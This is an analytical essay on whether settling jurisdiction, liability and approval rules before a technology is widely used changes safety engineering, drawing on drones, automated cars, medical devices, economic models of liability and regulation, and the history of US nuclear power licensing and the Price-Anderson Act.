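# Does settling legal authority before deployment change how safety is engineered?

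## What it means to settle legal authority before deployment

Legal authority over a technology is the power to set, apply and enforce rules for it, together with the rules on who is responsible for harm. Governments have sometimes settled that authority before a technology was widely used, as the United States did with civilian nuclear power, and sometimes years afterwards. Whether the timing changes what engineers do is an open question, and it matters now to governments deciding how to treat frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them.

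Two American products show the difference. In April 2019 Wing, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, became the first drone-delivery company to receive an air carrier certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The certificate opened the way to commercial deliveries in Blacksburg, Virginia (FAA, 2019). To get it, Wing had to write extensive manuals, set up training routines and create a safety hierarchy, as any air carrier must, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Alphabet's drone delivery business cleared for takeoff by FAA* (2019). Carmakers, by contrast, needed no federal approval before they began selling "Level 2" driver assistance in the mid-2010s. These systems can steer and control speed together while the driver supervises. There is still no standard way to evaluate how safe they are, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated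 Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

### Four separate matters

A technology is "law-first" if lawmakers or courts settled jurisdiction and liability before large-scale deployment, the point at which people routinely use it outside trials, and "law-after" if they did so afterward. It would be premature to call the drone "law-first" and the driver assistance "law-after". Governments rarely settle everything at once, so it helps to consider four matters separately: who regulates, what standard applies, who pays for harm, and whether anyone needs permission before use.

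Jurisdiction determines which body, at which level of government, may regulate or judge an activity. Congress had settled this for both products long before anyone built them. The FAA controlled how aircraft fly, and drones are aircraft. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversaw vehicle safety, while the states oversaw drivers.

Standards can lag far behind. On 3 December 2026, Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported that the final rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight was still under government review, four days before its legal deadline. In July 2026, federal officials were still developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

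In *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology*, Owens, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, defended such delay on engineering grounds. By statute, the agency's standards need objective, repeatable tests, and nobody can write one for a design that is still changing. Owens added that the agency had mandated airbags early without important information about them, and that those airbags killed or seriously injured people sitting too close to the steering wheel. In the meantime, every vehicle is subject to a general standard that it not present an unreasonable risk to safety. Owens's argument is a good one against early technical rules, but it is much weaker against deciding early who pays, or against making a company show its evidence before it sells.

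Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. The general law of accidents governed liability for both products from the first day, though nobody knew exactly how judges would apply it to an automated system.

So the two products differ mainly in the permission they require. A drone delivery operator must complete a five-phase certification, obtain authorisation to use the airspace and get a waiver or exemption to fly beyond the pilot's sight, according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*. Federal officials issue no equivalent permit for a car. A regulator can require permission before a detailed standard exists. In *Developing Danger*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposes that the developer of a risky system should define what level of risk is reasonable, publish its argument and answer comments. The developer could sell the system only once the regulator found the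 argument reasonable.

### Liability, approval and preemption

American accident law usually applies the rule of negligence, under which people must take reasonable care towards those they could hurt, and must pay if they did not. Suppose a carmaker sells a steering assistant that keeps working after the driver has fallen asleep, and the car hits a cyclist. The cyclist must show that a reasonably careful maker would have built in a check on the driver. Borson and Xu (2022), in *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, point out that courts decide case by case and after the event, so a maker cannot know whether a design was reasonable until somebody sues.

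Strict liability makes a party liable for the harm it causes, whether or not it was careful. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which the legal restatement quoted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* describes as carrying a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm. Blasting is the usual example. If a demolition firm's charge throws rock through a neighbour's roof, the firm pays for the roof even if it took every precaution.

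Under premarket approval, nobody may sell or use a product until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires this approval for most devices in its highest risk class, such as those that sustain life, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)*. A company with a new artificial heart valve must argue in its application that its studies are valid scientific evidence, discuss adverse effects, and set out any further studies or surveillance it plans after approval, according to the FDA's *PMA Application Contents*.

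American carmakers work under self-certification instead: the maker declares that its product meets the standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. A company launching a new model certifies that the brakes and mirrors comply, then sells it. NHTSA can later test the car, investigate defects and order a recall. NHTSA (2020) restated the maker's side of this, which is a ban on selling non-compliant vehicles and a duty to certify. (Borson and Xu write in one place that private auditors certify against the US standards. That looks like a slip, since elsewhere they describe the American system as self-certification.)

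Preemption is the displacement of state law, including state liability suits, by federal law. In the sleeping driver example, if a federal standard specified exactly how cars must monitor drivers and the maker had met it, the maker's lawyers could argue that the standard blocks the cyclist's suit in state court. A federal decision about standards can therefore determine who pays, whether or not Congress considered liability.

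### What safety engineers do

Safety engineering means finding hazards, designing against them, and testing, documenting and monitoring a system to keep its risk acceptable. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates the discipline to around 1950. One of its examples, a syringe pump that delivers a drug at the wrong rate, illustrates these steps.

A pump running at the wrong rate is a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm. In fault tree analysis, engineers work back from the hazard to the combinations of basic faults, such as a sticking valve, that could cause it. They also take each component and ask what would happen if it failed. Engineers have to examine the pump's intended function too, because it can cause harm without any failure, for instance if nurses misread a display that works as designed.

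Engineers then aim to design the system so that no single fault can cause the hazard. They might add a second flow sensor, but if both sensors run the same software, one bug can disable both at once. The design is then checked against its safety requirements through tests, analysis and review, with more rigour where failure would do more damage.

The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In many industries, engineers start the safety case early, independent assessors examine it, and a regulator relies on it when deciding whether to approve the system. Monitoring continues once hospitals have the pump. If it reveals a hazard that everyone missed, the maker faces a retrofit, which means adding a safety measure to a system already designed or in use. This usually costs more than including the measure in the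 original design.

Frontier AI developers, by contrast, have safety frameworks that McDermid and colleagues found centred on what a model can do, which the developers measure with benchmarks and by having experts try to provoke bad behaviour. The developers gave less attention to context of use, which is unsurprising for a general-purpose product.

If the order of law and deployment changes any of this work, outsiders should be able to find traces of it in a system's architecture, documents, staffing, test evidence and incident data. Architecture is the strongest evidence because it is the hardest to fake. The Congressional Research Service notes that most American deployments of driverless vehicles keep a steering wheel and pedals to conform to federal standards written for human drivers. The law plainly shaped those vehicles, though not obviously towards safety. Manuals and job titles are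 easier to observe, but a company can produce both without changing its product. Wing's manuals show that the FAA's process changed how Wing organised itself, but not whether it changed the aircraft. Test records fall somewhere between, depending on who ran the tests and who checked them.

Incident data comes closest to measuring what people care about, but it is easy to misread. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required manufacturers to report crashes in which automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The agency has amended the order three times, and in 2025 it changed which incidents must be reported. A later fall in reports could be due to that change alone.

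### Inherited rules

Borson, a lawyer, and Xu, an aerospace engineer, argue that designers can largely predict the law for a new autonomous product from its sector. They call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make it hard to change course even when another course would be better, as with the QWERTY keyboard. A regulator already has trained staff and procedures, and adapting them is easier than starting again. To describe the regulation a product inherits from its sector, Borson and Xu ask who the regulator is, how it regulates (voluntary standards, insurance conditions, negligence suits or specific rules) and how the requirements are enforced.

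They test the idea on fail-safe requirements, the rules for what a system must do when something goes wrong. For autonomous aircraft, they expect the FAA to require an outcome, such as the aircraft taking a predetermined action whenever it loses contact with its operator. The maker would have to prove by test or analysis that the design achieves this outcome before the FAA certified it, and non-binding guidance would describe acceptable methods.

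For cars, federal regulators, states and juries each apply part of the same principle. Federal officials might require particular equipment, such as both a camera and a laser sensor, or limit automation to certain roads and weather. Makers would probably certify their own compliance. California already requires companies to describe how a vehicle will react outside the conditions it can handle, and enforces this through its permits. A jury might separately find a maker negligent because its software failed to respond to an inattentive driver. Federal law could override both the state rule and the verdict.

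Borson and Xu do not work through the exercise for medical devices, but their account of the sector suggests the likely result. When the FDA cleared two machine-learning diagnostic tools, one for eye disease and one for breast abnormalities, it required software verification and validation as well as performance tests. Manufacturers would presumably have to demonstrate a fail-safe feature to the agency before sale too.

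Borson and Xu acknowledge that these are forecasts, and the record since 2022 supports them only in part. The FAA, the expected agency, used the expected process to propose a rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. But Ryan reports that the proposal would require pilots of some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, which is hardly a rule inherited from crewed aviation. Inheritance seems a better guide to which agency will regulate, and by what process, than to what the rules will contain.

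It is also a poor guide when a technology has no predecessor. Borson and Xu expect judges then to extend general principles such as negligence case by case, and regulators to impose rules that do not fit, such as requiring a human operator. A general-purpose AI model belongs to no single sector, so it is closer to having no predecessor, at least until somebody builds it into a car or a medical device.

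### Why comparing sectors proves little by itself

The table places each case on the four matters.

| Case | Who regulates | What standard | Who pays for harm | Permission before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Federal commission | General safety duty first, detailed design criteria later | Special federal scheme from 1957, with a cap | Construction permit and operating licence |
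| Commercial drones, US | FAA | Small-drone rules from 2016; rule for routine flights beyond sight pending in early December 2026 | General accident law | Certificate and waiver or exemption for delivery |
| Medical software, US | FDA, where the software counts as a device | Safety and effectiveness; software design rules later | State accident law, with some preemption | Varies with risk |
| Automated driving, US | NHTSA for vehicles, states for drivers and operation | No unreasonable risk; behavioural rules in development in 2026 | State accident law | No general federal permit; permits in some states |
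| Automated driving, Britain | National government | Statutory benchmark of a careful and competent human driver | Insurer first | Authorisation under a 2024 Act |
| Automated driving, Germany and UN rules | Federal and state authorities | German statute and UN technical rules | Vehicle keeper without fault, through compulsory insurance | Vehicle approval and approved operating area |
| Internet platforms, US | No dedicated regulator | No general standard for users' posts | Usually the user who posted; broad immunity for platforms | None |

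Danger may explain why nuclear plants have both early licensing and elaborate backup systems while social networks have neither, so such a table does not show that the law led to the backup systems. In *The Future of Legal and Ethical Regulations for Autonomous Robotics*, Xu and Borson (2018) remark that people put up with failures in their phones that they would not accept in a nuclear power plant, and expect this tolerance of risk to shape liability as well as regulation. Smith finds the case for licensing strongest where a failure would gravely and irreversibly harm people who never chose to use the product. Engineers have strong reasons to be careful with those products whatever the law requires.

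Sectors where the law came before deployment may spend more on safety for reasons unrelated to the law. Suppose that, whatever the law, firms in dangerous sectors spend 20 per cent of their development budgets on safety and firms in milder sectors spend 5 per cent. If legislators always acted before deployment in the dangerous sectors and after it in the milder ones, the sectors with early laws would spend 15 percentage points more, but the law would have caused none of the difference.

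Causation could also run in the other direction. If regulators can write precise standards only for mature technologies, as Owens holds, then the law may be clear because the engineering had already stabilized.

Comparisons are more informative when the danger is roughly constant. For example, similar automated vehicles operate under different laws in the United States, Britain and Germany, though companies choose where to launch and may favor places with the easiest rules. Another option is to compare a single industry before and after a change in its liability or approval rules, ideally alongside a similar group that the change did not affect. But lawmakers often act just after a serious accident, when engineers might have changed their designs anyway.

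## Why the order of law and deployment could change engineering

Even before a law exists for engineers to comply with, their managers can act on the law they expect. If the order of law and deployment affects engineering, it probably does so by changing what a firm expects to pay for harm and what it expects a safeguard to cost now or later.

Economists have mostly modelled the choice between liability and regulation, and less often when lawmakers should settle either one. Regulators impose requirements before an accident and courts order payment after one, but lawmakers can settle the rules for either early or late. Congress could pass a strict liability rule ten years before the first sale, and firms would still pay nothing under it until somebody got hurt.

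### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. One is knowledge, which favors liability when a firm understands its product's risks better than officials do, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. Another is administrative cost. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give the example of someone felling a tree in their yard, where the threat of a suit is cheaper than a permit system. For air pollution, they think rules are cheaper than having every victim sue.

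Shavell's other two considerations weaken liability. A firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, or it may never face a suit, for instance because nobody can trace a lung disease to a factory where the victim worked twenty years earlier.

A firm's inability to pay damages matters most for technologies that could do great harm. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and cuts the chance of a harm of 1,000 from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Expected harm falls from 20 to 10, so society saves 10 by spending 5. But a firm with assets of 100 can lose no more than 100. Under strict liability, its expected payment falls only from 2 to 1, so it will not spend 5 on the precaution. The precaution would be worth buying only if the firm had assets of more than 500. Negligence law helps a little, because a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing, but this firm would still save only 2.

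The chance of not being sued has the same effect on rich firms. If a firm could pay in full but expects only four in ten victims to sue, taking the precaution saves it 4 instead of 10.

Premarket approval avoids both problems because a regulator can refuse permission until the firm takes the precaution, but the regulator has to know about the precaution. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation is adequate alone, because firms may not pay for the harm they cause and regulators lack information, and that using both is generally better. As Kolstad and colleagues describe the argument, a single required level of care is too strict for firms that could do little damage and too lax for firms that could do a lot. The threat of liability can then lead the more dangerous firms to take more care than required.

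### When nobody knows what courts will require

Kolstad and colleagues found a reason to combine the tools even if every firm can pay and every victim sues. Because courts judge negligence only after an accident, the firm has to choose its level of precaution, x, without knowing how much they will require. It therefore minimises

C(x) + R(x)A(x),

where C is the cost of precaution, A is the expected cost of accidents, and R is the chance that a court will find x inadequate. Society would want it to minimise C(x) + A(x).

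Legal uncertainty can lead a firm to take too few precautions. For example, a firm with ample assets might consider the precaution that costs 5 and saves society 10. If courts are so unpredictable that the firm has a 40 per cent chance of losing whether or not it takes the precaution, taking it cuts the firm's expected liability from 8 to 4. The firm would spend 5 to save 4, so it has a financial reason not to take the precaution.

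Uncertainty can also make the firm spend too much on precautions. Suppose it has taken the precaution but still has a 40 per cent chance of losing in court. A further measure would cost 3 and reduce expected harm by only 1, but it would make the firm certain to win. The firm gains by buying it, because it avoids 4 in expected liability. This is at least one explanation for the defensive paperwork that engineers complain about.

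Kolstad and colleagues proved that firms take too little precaution when uncertainty about the legal standard is large enough, and too much when it is small enough. They gave genetic engineering, a new technology, as an example of large uncertainty and car accidents as an example of small uncertainty. When uncertainty is large, a minimum safety standard helps because firms know that no court will accept less. Regulators should set the minimum below the ideal level of precaution, since liability will push firms some way above it. When uncertainty is small, a minimum makes the excess precaution worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the published version, completed the argument with one mild extra assumption.

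A modest minimum standard, set early, should do the most good for a new technology whose makers cannot predict what a jury will think. Choosing negligence as the rule would not be enough, because makers would still be uncertain about what negligence law will require.

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) models firms that never start because courts might wrongly hold them liable. Some firms in the model need a precaution and others are safe without it. A court can see whether a firm took the precaution, but it sometimes misjudges whether the firm needed to. Suppose a safe firm has a 1 per cent chance of an accident, courts misjudge one such case in five, and damages are 5,000. The firm then expects to pay 10 in damages for omitting a precaution it didn't need. If it stands to earn 8, it stays out of the market, even if its product would be worth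 30 to everyone else.

A regulator who classifies a firm as safe before launch can reduce or remove the firm's liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would let compliance block lawsuits entirely only where an activity is so valuable that society benefits even when firms carry it out negligently. They think some vaccines might qualify but aircraft maintenance would not.

Two features of this model weaken a simple case for settling the law early. First, the benefit comes from regulators' expertise. If regulators make the same mistakes as courts, regulation alone does no better than courts alone, and an expert's assessment is at least as useful at trial as before launch. Second, early classification brings more products to market without making each one safer, because courts in the model can already induce the right precautions.

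### Designing a safeguard in or adding it later

The most obvious reason timing might matter to an engineer is the cost of changing a finished design, which none of these models includes.

Suppose a firm can design a safeguard into its product for 10, or retrofit it for 40 if lawmakers later require it. Let q be the chance that they will. Leaving the safeguard out has an expected cost of 40q, so the firm designs it in when q exceeds 0.25. Now suppose the extra design work also delays the launch, and a rival's head start costs the firm 15 in lost profit. Designing the safeguard in then costs 25, so the firm does it only when q exceeds 0.625.

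A start-up may have even less reason to prepare for the requirement early. If it has an even chance of still being in business when the requirement arrives, its expected retrofit cost is 20q. Preparing early is then worthwhile only if q exceeds 0.5, and if the delay is included, it isn't worthwhile at any probability.

If lawmakers announce the requirement at the start, q becomes 1. The 15 may disappear too, because the firm's rivals have to do the same work. But lawmakers could instead assure firms early on that nobody will ever require the safeguard, which would set q to 0. And if q was already 0.5 and the safeguard caused no delay, the firm would have built it anyway. The effect of the law depends on whether it moves the firm's expectations across its threshold, and a credible draft or a strongly worded speech might do that just as well as a statute.

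Lawmakers who act early can also require the wrong safeguard. The firm then pays 10 for it and later 40 to retrofit the right one. If the chance of this mistake is w, the expected cost of the early rule is 10 + 40w. If lawmakers instead wait until everyone knows the right answer, the firm is certain to pay 40 for a retrofit. Ignoring any harm in the meantime, the early rule is cheaper when w is below 0.75.

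That is a generous margin for error, but it depends heavily on the numbers:

| Change to the example | The early rule is cheaper while w is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Waiting also allows harm of 60, which only the right safeguard prevents | 0.90 |
| The wrong safeguard itself causes harm of 20 | 0.50 |
| A retrofit costs 12 instead of 40 | about 0.17 |

The third row resembles Owens's example of the early airbags. The last row could describe software that its maker can update remotely. When retrofits are that cheap, lawmakers have good reason to wait, unless people are getting hurt in the meantime.

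These calculations put rough numbers on what Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's development, nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and Educational Technology*). In the example, w represents the early ignorance, and the gap between 10 and 40 represents the added expense of changing the technology late.

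Collingridge wanted people to keep technologies easy to correct, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. In the example, that means reducing the 40. The dilemma is also much less severe for a rule on who pays, because such a rule does not involve choosing a safeguard, though it will do little if the maker cannot pay.

### Learning from products already in use

Waiting also lets people learn about a product by using it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, modelled a regulator who can either block an activity at the start or allow it, observe the effects and later order the firm to undo it at a cost. They found that the regulator should block the activity at the start only if it looks harmful on average and undoing it would cost more than some threshold.

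Suppose a product is equally likely to benefit society by 10 a year or harm it by 14, and nobody can find out which without a year's use. On average, it loses 2 a year. But if the regulator allows it for one year and withdraws it if it proves harmful, the first year loses 2 on average and the second gains 5, minus half the cost of undoing the deployment. Allowing it is therefore worthwhile if undoing it costs less than 6. If the second period lasted three years instead of one, the threshold would rise to 26, because the regulator could use the information for longer.

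The possibility of reversal affects firms too. Some may abandon a product that is worth having on average because they would bear the cost of undoing it. The regulator might then do better to promise not to review its decision. Other firms may behave better to avoid a reversal. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that WhatsApp limited message forwarding to gain goodwill with policymakers.

Their most useful result for engineering is that, in their model, firms that can choose how hard their product is to undo make it harder than is good for society. The model therefore predicts an effect that would be visible in a system's architecture. Facebook, for example, began integrating its systems with WhatsApp's after American and European authorities had cleared the purchase, which made a break-up costlier. Facebook may also have had ordinary technical reasons, so the example illustrates the incentive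 but doesn't prove that it was decisive.

In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) asked what happens to a firm's own research into harm when the regulator can act only after launch. The firm divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating the harm the product might do. Money spent on investigation makes successful development less likely, and any findings become public. After launch, the regulator can investigate, fine the firm up to its entire profit if there is proof of harm, or try to ban the product without proof.

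They found that any set of powers that leads the regulator to make efficient decisions also leads the firm to spend nothing on investigating harm. If expected harm is modest, the regulator leaves the product on the market unless someone proves it harmful, so the firm can only lose by investigating. If expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes how harmful it is. The firm still has no incentive to investigate, because in this model the regulator investigates efficiently only if fines are at their maximum, and the firm would then earn nothing from a product it had saved from a ban.

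Lawmakers can restore the firm's interest in investigating by keeping fines moderate and allowing bans without proof, but the regulator then makes worse decisions. In one numerical example, a product is worth 2 before counting its harm, and half of that goes to consumers. With expected harm of 1.49, an ideal planner would have the firm devote 40 per cent of its resources to investigation, but under the best available rules it devotes none. With expected harm of 1.65, the best rules get it to devote 38 per cent. If expected harm is below the benefit to consumers, no combination of these powers gets the firm to investigate.

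Competition makes each firm less willing to investigate. In another example, a monopolist puts 47.5 per cent of its resources into investigation. Each of two rivals puts in nothing when a small lead in development usually decides who wins the market, and about 31 per cent when luck matters more. When luck matters more, the two rivals together are slightly more likely than the monopolist to discover the harm.

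In this model, the regulator has its powers from the beginning but uses them late. Makers of a technology could therefore have no reason to look for hazards before launch, even when legal authority is settled before deployment. When the rules amount to premarket approval, a firm earns nothing without evidence, so it investigates more than is efficient.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. Figueroa and colleagues mainly considered products that makers cannot easily modify after discovering the harm, such as asbestos or lead paint. A company that can repair its product has an additional reason to look for faults, and the model leaves that reason out. Figueroa and colleagues also assume that firms cannot hide what they find, and say that relaxing this assumption could shift the result in either direction.

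*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares how liability, withdrawal orders and premarket approval affect testing. In its model, a firm can pay to test a product that is either good or bad for society, and everyone keeps learning about the product after launch. An unregulated firm would launch immediately and never withdraw, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad.

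Strict liability for the full damage corrects this if the firm also captures the full benefit of a good product. If much of the benefit goes to other people, full liability makes the firm give up on promising products too soon. Henry and colleagues would rely on approval alone, with fairly lenient standards, when those outside benefits are large enough. When the benefits are small, they would add liability, because firms otherwise keep testing poor prospects for too long.

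Liability and withdrawal orders can also lead to different launch dates, even if both would remove a bad product at the same point. If testing is cheap, the firm launches later under the threat of a withdrawal order than under liability, because a later launch postpones the day it might have to leave the market.

Henry and colleagues think actual regulation fits this pattern. Drugs, which have large benefits to society, must pass demanding clinical trials but rarely lead to liability. Aircraft are easier to certify, but the threat of liability is serious. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they rank only a few sectors and rely on judgement to do so.

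*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that honestly believes its product is safer than the rest of society thinks it is. Making such a developer pay for any harm it causes will not be enough. Suppose it could take the earlier precaution, which halves the chance of a harm of 1,000. If the developer puts the initial chance at 0.2 per cent, when it is really 2 per cent, it expects the precaution to save it 1. However rich the developer is, it will refuse to spend 5, just like the firm with assets of 100. The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, but the right charge depends on what the developer believes, and developers would have an incentive to misreport that.

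The proposed solution has two stages. If uncertainty about harm is low, the regulator allows full release. If it is high, the regulator limits the first release to a set number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the product or order its withdrawal. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome, even when developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause. It also helps with both halves of Collingridge's dilemma, since a limited release can reveal effects before too many people depend on the product.

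Developers in the model sometimes run limited tests voluntarily, but on more people than the regulator would allow. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its AI model Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example. The example shows that a developer may limit a release without being required to, but it doesn't show that developers will generally choose the right limit.

The model assumes that the regulator's beliefs about risk are correct and that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. If the regulator were mistaken, the same policy could keep good products from the public. The second stage also works only if the release can be reversed. Otherwise, the regulator has to permit or forbid the product at the outset, based on its expected benefits and harms.

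### Predictions for the cases

The models make different predictions about what firms and their engineers will do, and each could turn out to be wrong.

| Mechanism | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Costly retrofits | Firms that expect a requirement include the safeguard in the first design; others add it after the rule arrives | Safeguards appear at the same stage whatever firms expected |
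| Mistaken early rules | Sectors with early technical standards have to replace more of their required safeguards | Early standards need little correction |
| Inability to pay | Approval rules or compulsory insurance change the designs of poorer firms most | Rich and poor firms change equally |
| Unpredictable courts | A clear minimum standard raises precautions most where the technology is new | Precautions rise as much in familiar technologies |
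| Court errors | Early protection from liability brings in more products, without making each one safer | Entry stays the same, or safety changes as well |
| Costly reversal | Firms make products harder to undo when regulators act after launch | Products are as easy to withdraw as those with prior approval |
| Penalties for discovering harm | Firms research hazards more before launch when permission depends on the evidence | They do similar research without an approval rule |

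Some of these effects would be hard to tell apart in a single case. A company seeking a licence might add a backup system because the regulator demanded it, because retrofitting one later would be expensive, or because its own tests revealed a fault. Dated design documents could help, especially if they show whether the company added the backup before the rule, before the first application or after an accident.

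The regulator's expertise also complicates the question of timing. If Schwartzstein and Shleifer are right about where the benefit of regulation comes from, an experienced regulator who arrives late should do better than a novice who arrives early. The FAA had decades of experience with aircraft before it certified a delivery drone, while the first nuclear regulators had no commercial plants to learn from.

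## Nuclear power: licence and liability fixed before the commercial fleet

Until 1954 no American company could legally build a nuclear power plant. The Atomic Energy Act of that year ended the government's monopoly and gave one federal body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the power to license private reactors. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act settled who would pay for an accident. Jurisdiction and liability were therefore both settled before large-scale deployment, which began about a decade later. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) counts four reactor sales in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Walker and Wellock were both historians at the agency that succeeded the AEC, though they often criticize it.

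The liability law came before the commercial fleet partly because the industry had asked for it and companies would not go ahead without it. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, far more than they offered any other industry, but a serious accident could cost more. A General Electric manager told Congress in 1957 that without further protection the company would stop work on a plant it was already building. Consolidated Edison said it would finish its Indian Point plant near New York but not load the fuel. Congress added $500 million of government cover, a figure that Senator Clinton Anderson chose rather arbitrarily.

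Anderson also used the bill to change licensing. In 1956 the AEC had allowed a group of utilities to start building an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo, although its own committee of outside experts had found too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The AEC also refused to show Michigan's governor the committee's report. The 1957 Act gave the committee a legal basis, made its reports on licence applications public and required a hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes but wanted the bill's insurance provisions.

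### Who pays after an accident

The reactor's owner must assume all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Under this arrangement, called channelling, victims do not have to work out whether the owner or a valve supplier was at fault. After a severe release the owner also gives up most legal defences, so victims have to show only their injury or damage, that the radioactive material caused it, and what it cost them. Congress added this waiver in 1966 because many states still required proof of fault.

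The money comes in layers:

| Part of the damage | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The site's private insurer |
| Next $15.0 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares of up to about $158 million per reactor |
| Next $0.8 billion or so | The same owners, through a 5 per cent surcharge |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress finds the money |

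Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. The insurer pays $0.5 billion, and reactor owners share the other $9.5 billion, which comes to $100 million per reactor. Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so they would take just over four years to pay in full.

The regulator can bring new reactors into the scheme until 31 December 2065, and a reactor already covered stays covered for as long as it operates. Reactors under 100 megawatts have a separate liability limit of $560 million, and the government pays whatever their required insurance does not.

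That is roughly how the scheme worked for every reactor in 1957. Congress began replacing the government's layer with the industry pool only in 1975. The government's obligation to large reactors effectively ended in November 1982, when the regulator licensed the 80th, according to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*. So while engineers were designing much of the present fleet, a utility would have paid almost nothing for harm to the public beyond its premiums and fees. If the law shaped those designs, it must have done so mainly through licensing.

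### What engineers had to show

A utility needed a construction permit before it could build and an operating licence before it could load fuel. To get the permit, it submitted a safety analysis covering the site, the construction specifications, the plan of operation and the safety features. AEC staff and the outside experts reviewed the analysis separately, and the commissioners decided whether to grant the permit. The AEC had few general design standards in the 1950s because nobody yet knew which type of reactor would succeed, so it judged each application on its own.

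The analysis focused on design-basis accidents, which a plant must be able to survive without endangering the public. For water-cooled reactors, the most important was a break in a large pipe carrying cooling water to the core. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the reactor shuts down, so a core without water can melt. Engineers had to assume the worst probable conditions and show that the plant would still not endanger the public.

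They did so with defence in depth, using several layers of protection so that one failure would not release radioactivity. Emergency systems would inject water into the core, sprays and filters would trap radioactive material, and a containment building, often a large dome, would hold any that remained. The AEC required backups for important equipment. It also preferred remote sites at first, but as utilities chose sites closer to cities, safety depended more on the equipment.

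The AEC could grant the permit while some safety questions were unresolved, provided it had "reasonable assurance" that the utility would answer them. This became risky when reactors grew. Between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued permits for 38 reactors larger than the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant, which had not yet started up. Operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. Manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion.

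The AEC set up a task force on meltdowns in 1966 at the urging of the outside experts. It reported the next year that a melting core could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended heavily on a cooling system that hardly anyone had tested. When researchers in Idaho tested it on a small model in 1970 and 1971, steam pressure kept the emergency water from the core, and about 90 per cent of the water flowed out through the break. The model core was only 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a real reactor, so the result was a warning but could not show that cooling would fail at full size.

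The AEC at first kept the results even from its oversight committee in Congress. In June 1971 it issued interim cooling criteria that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some plants might have to run at lower power. The final rule followed 135 days of hearings. This amounted to a retrofit, although the technology's regulator had been in place for 17 years.

Walker and Wellock give two reasons for the delay that have little to do with the date of the statute. The AEC's caseload grew by about 600 per cent between 1965 and 1970, but its regulatory staff grew by only about 50 per cent. The AEC also had a duty to promote nuclear power, and it moved money from safety research on existing designs to a new type of reactor. Congress split the agency in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975.

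### Fire, fault trees and a stuck valve

Two months later, a technician checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The plant had backup systems, but a single fire could reach the cables that served them, a problem engineers call common-mode failure.

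If each of two pumps fails once in 100 attempts, independently of the other, both fail together once in 10,000. But if a fire that disables both occurs once in 1,000 attempts, they fail together about once in 900. More reliable pumps would hardly lower that rate, because the fire causes most of the joint failures.

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to try to estimate how likely such combinations are, which analysing a fixed list of accidents does not reveal. They trace the chains of failures that could damage the core, estimate how often each would happen and how much harm it would do, and add up the results. In 1972 the AEC commissioned the first large assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, from a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The final version, published in October 1975, put the risk from nuclear power far below the risks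 from fires, dam failures or air crashes.

Many specialists admired the method, but some doubted that the team had found all the important paths to an accident, and others thought the data did not support the comparisons in the executive summary. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. The method remained in use, and Arceneaux and colleagues describe it as a regular NRC tool. They put the chance of a core damage incident at 5 per cent over ten years, presumably for all American reactors together.

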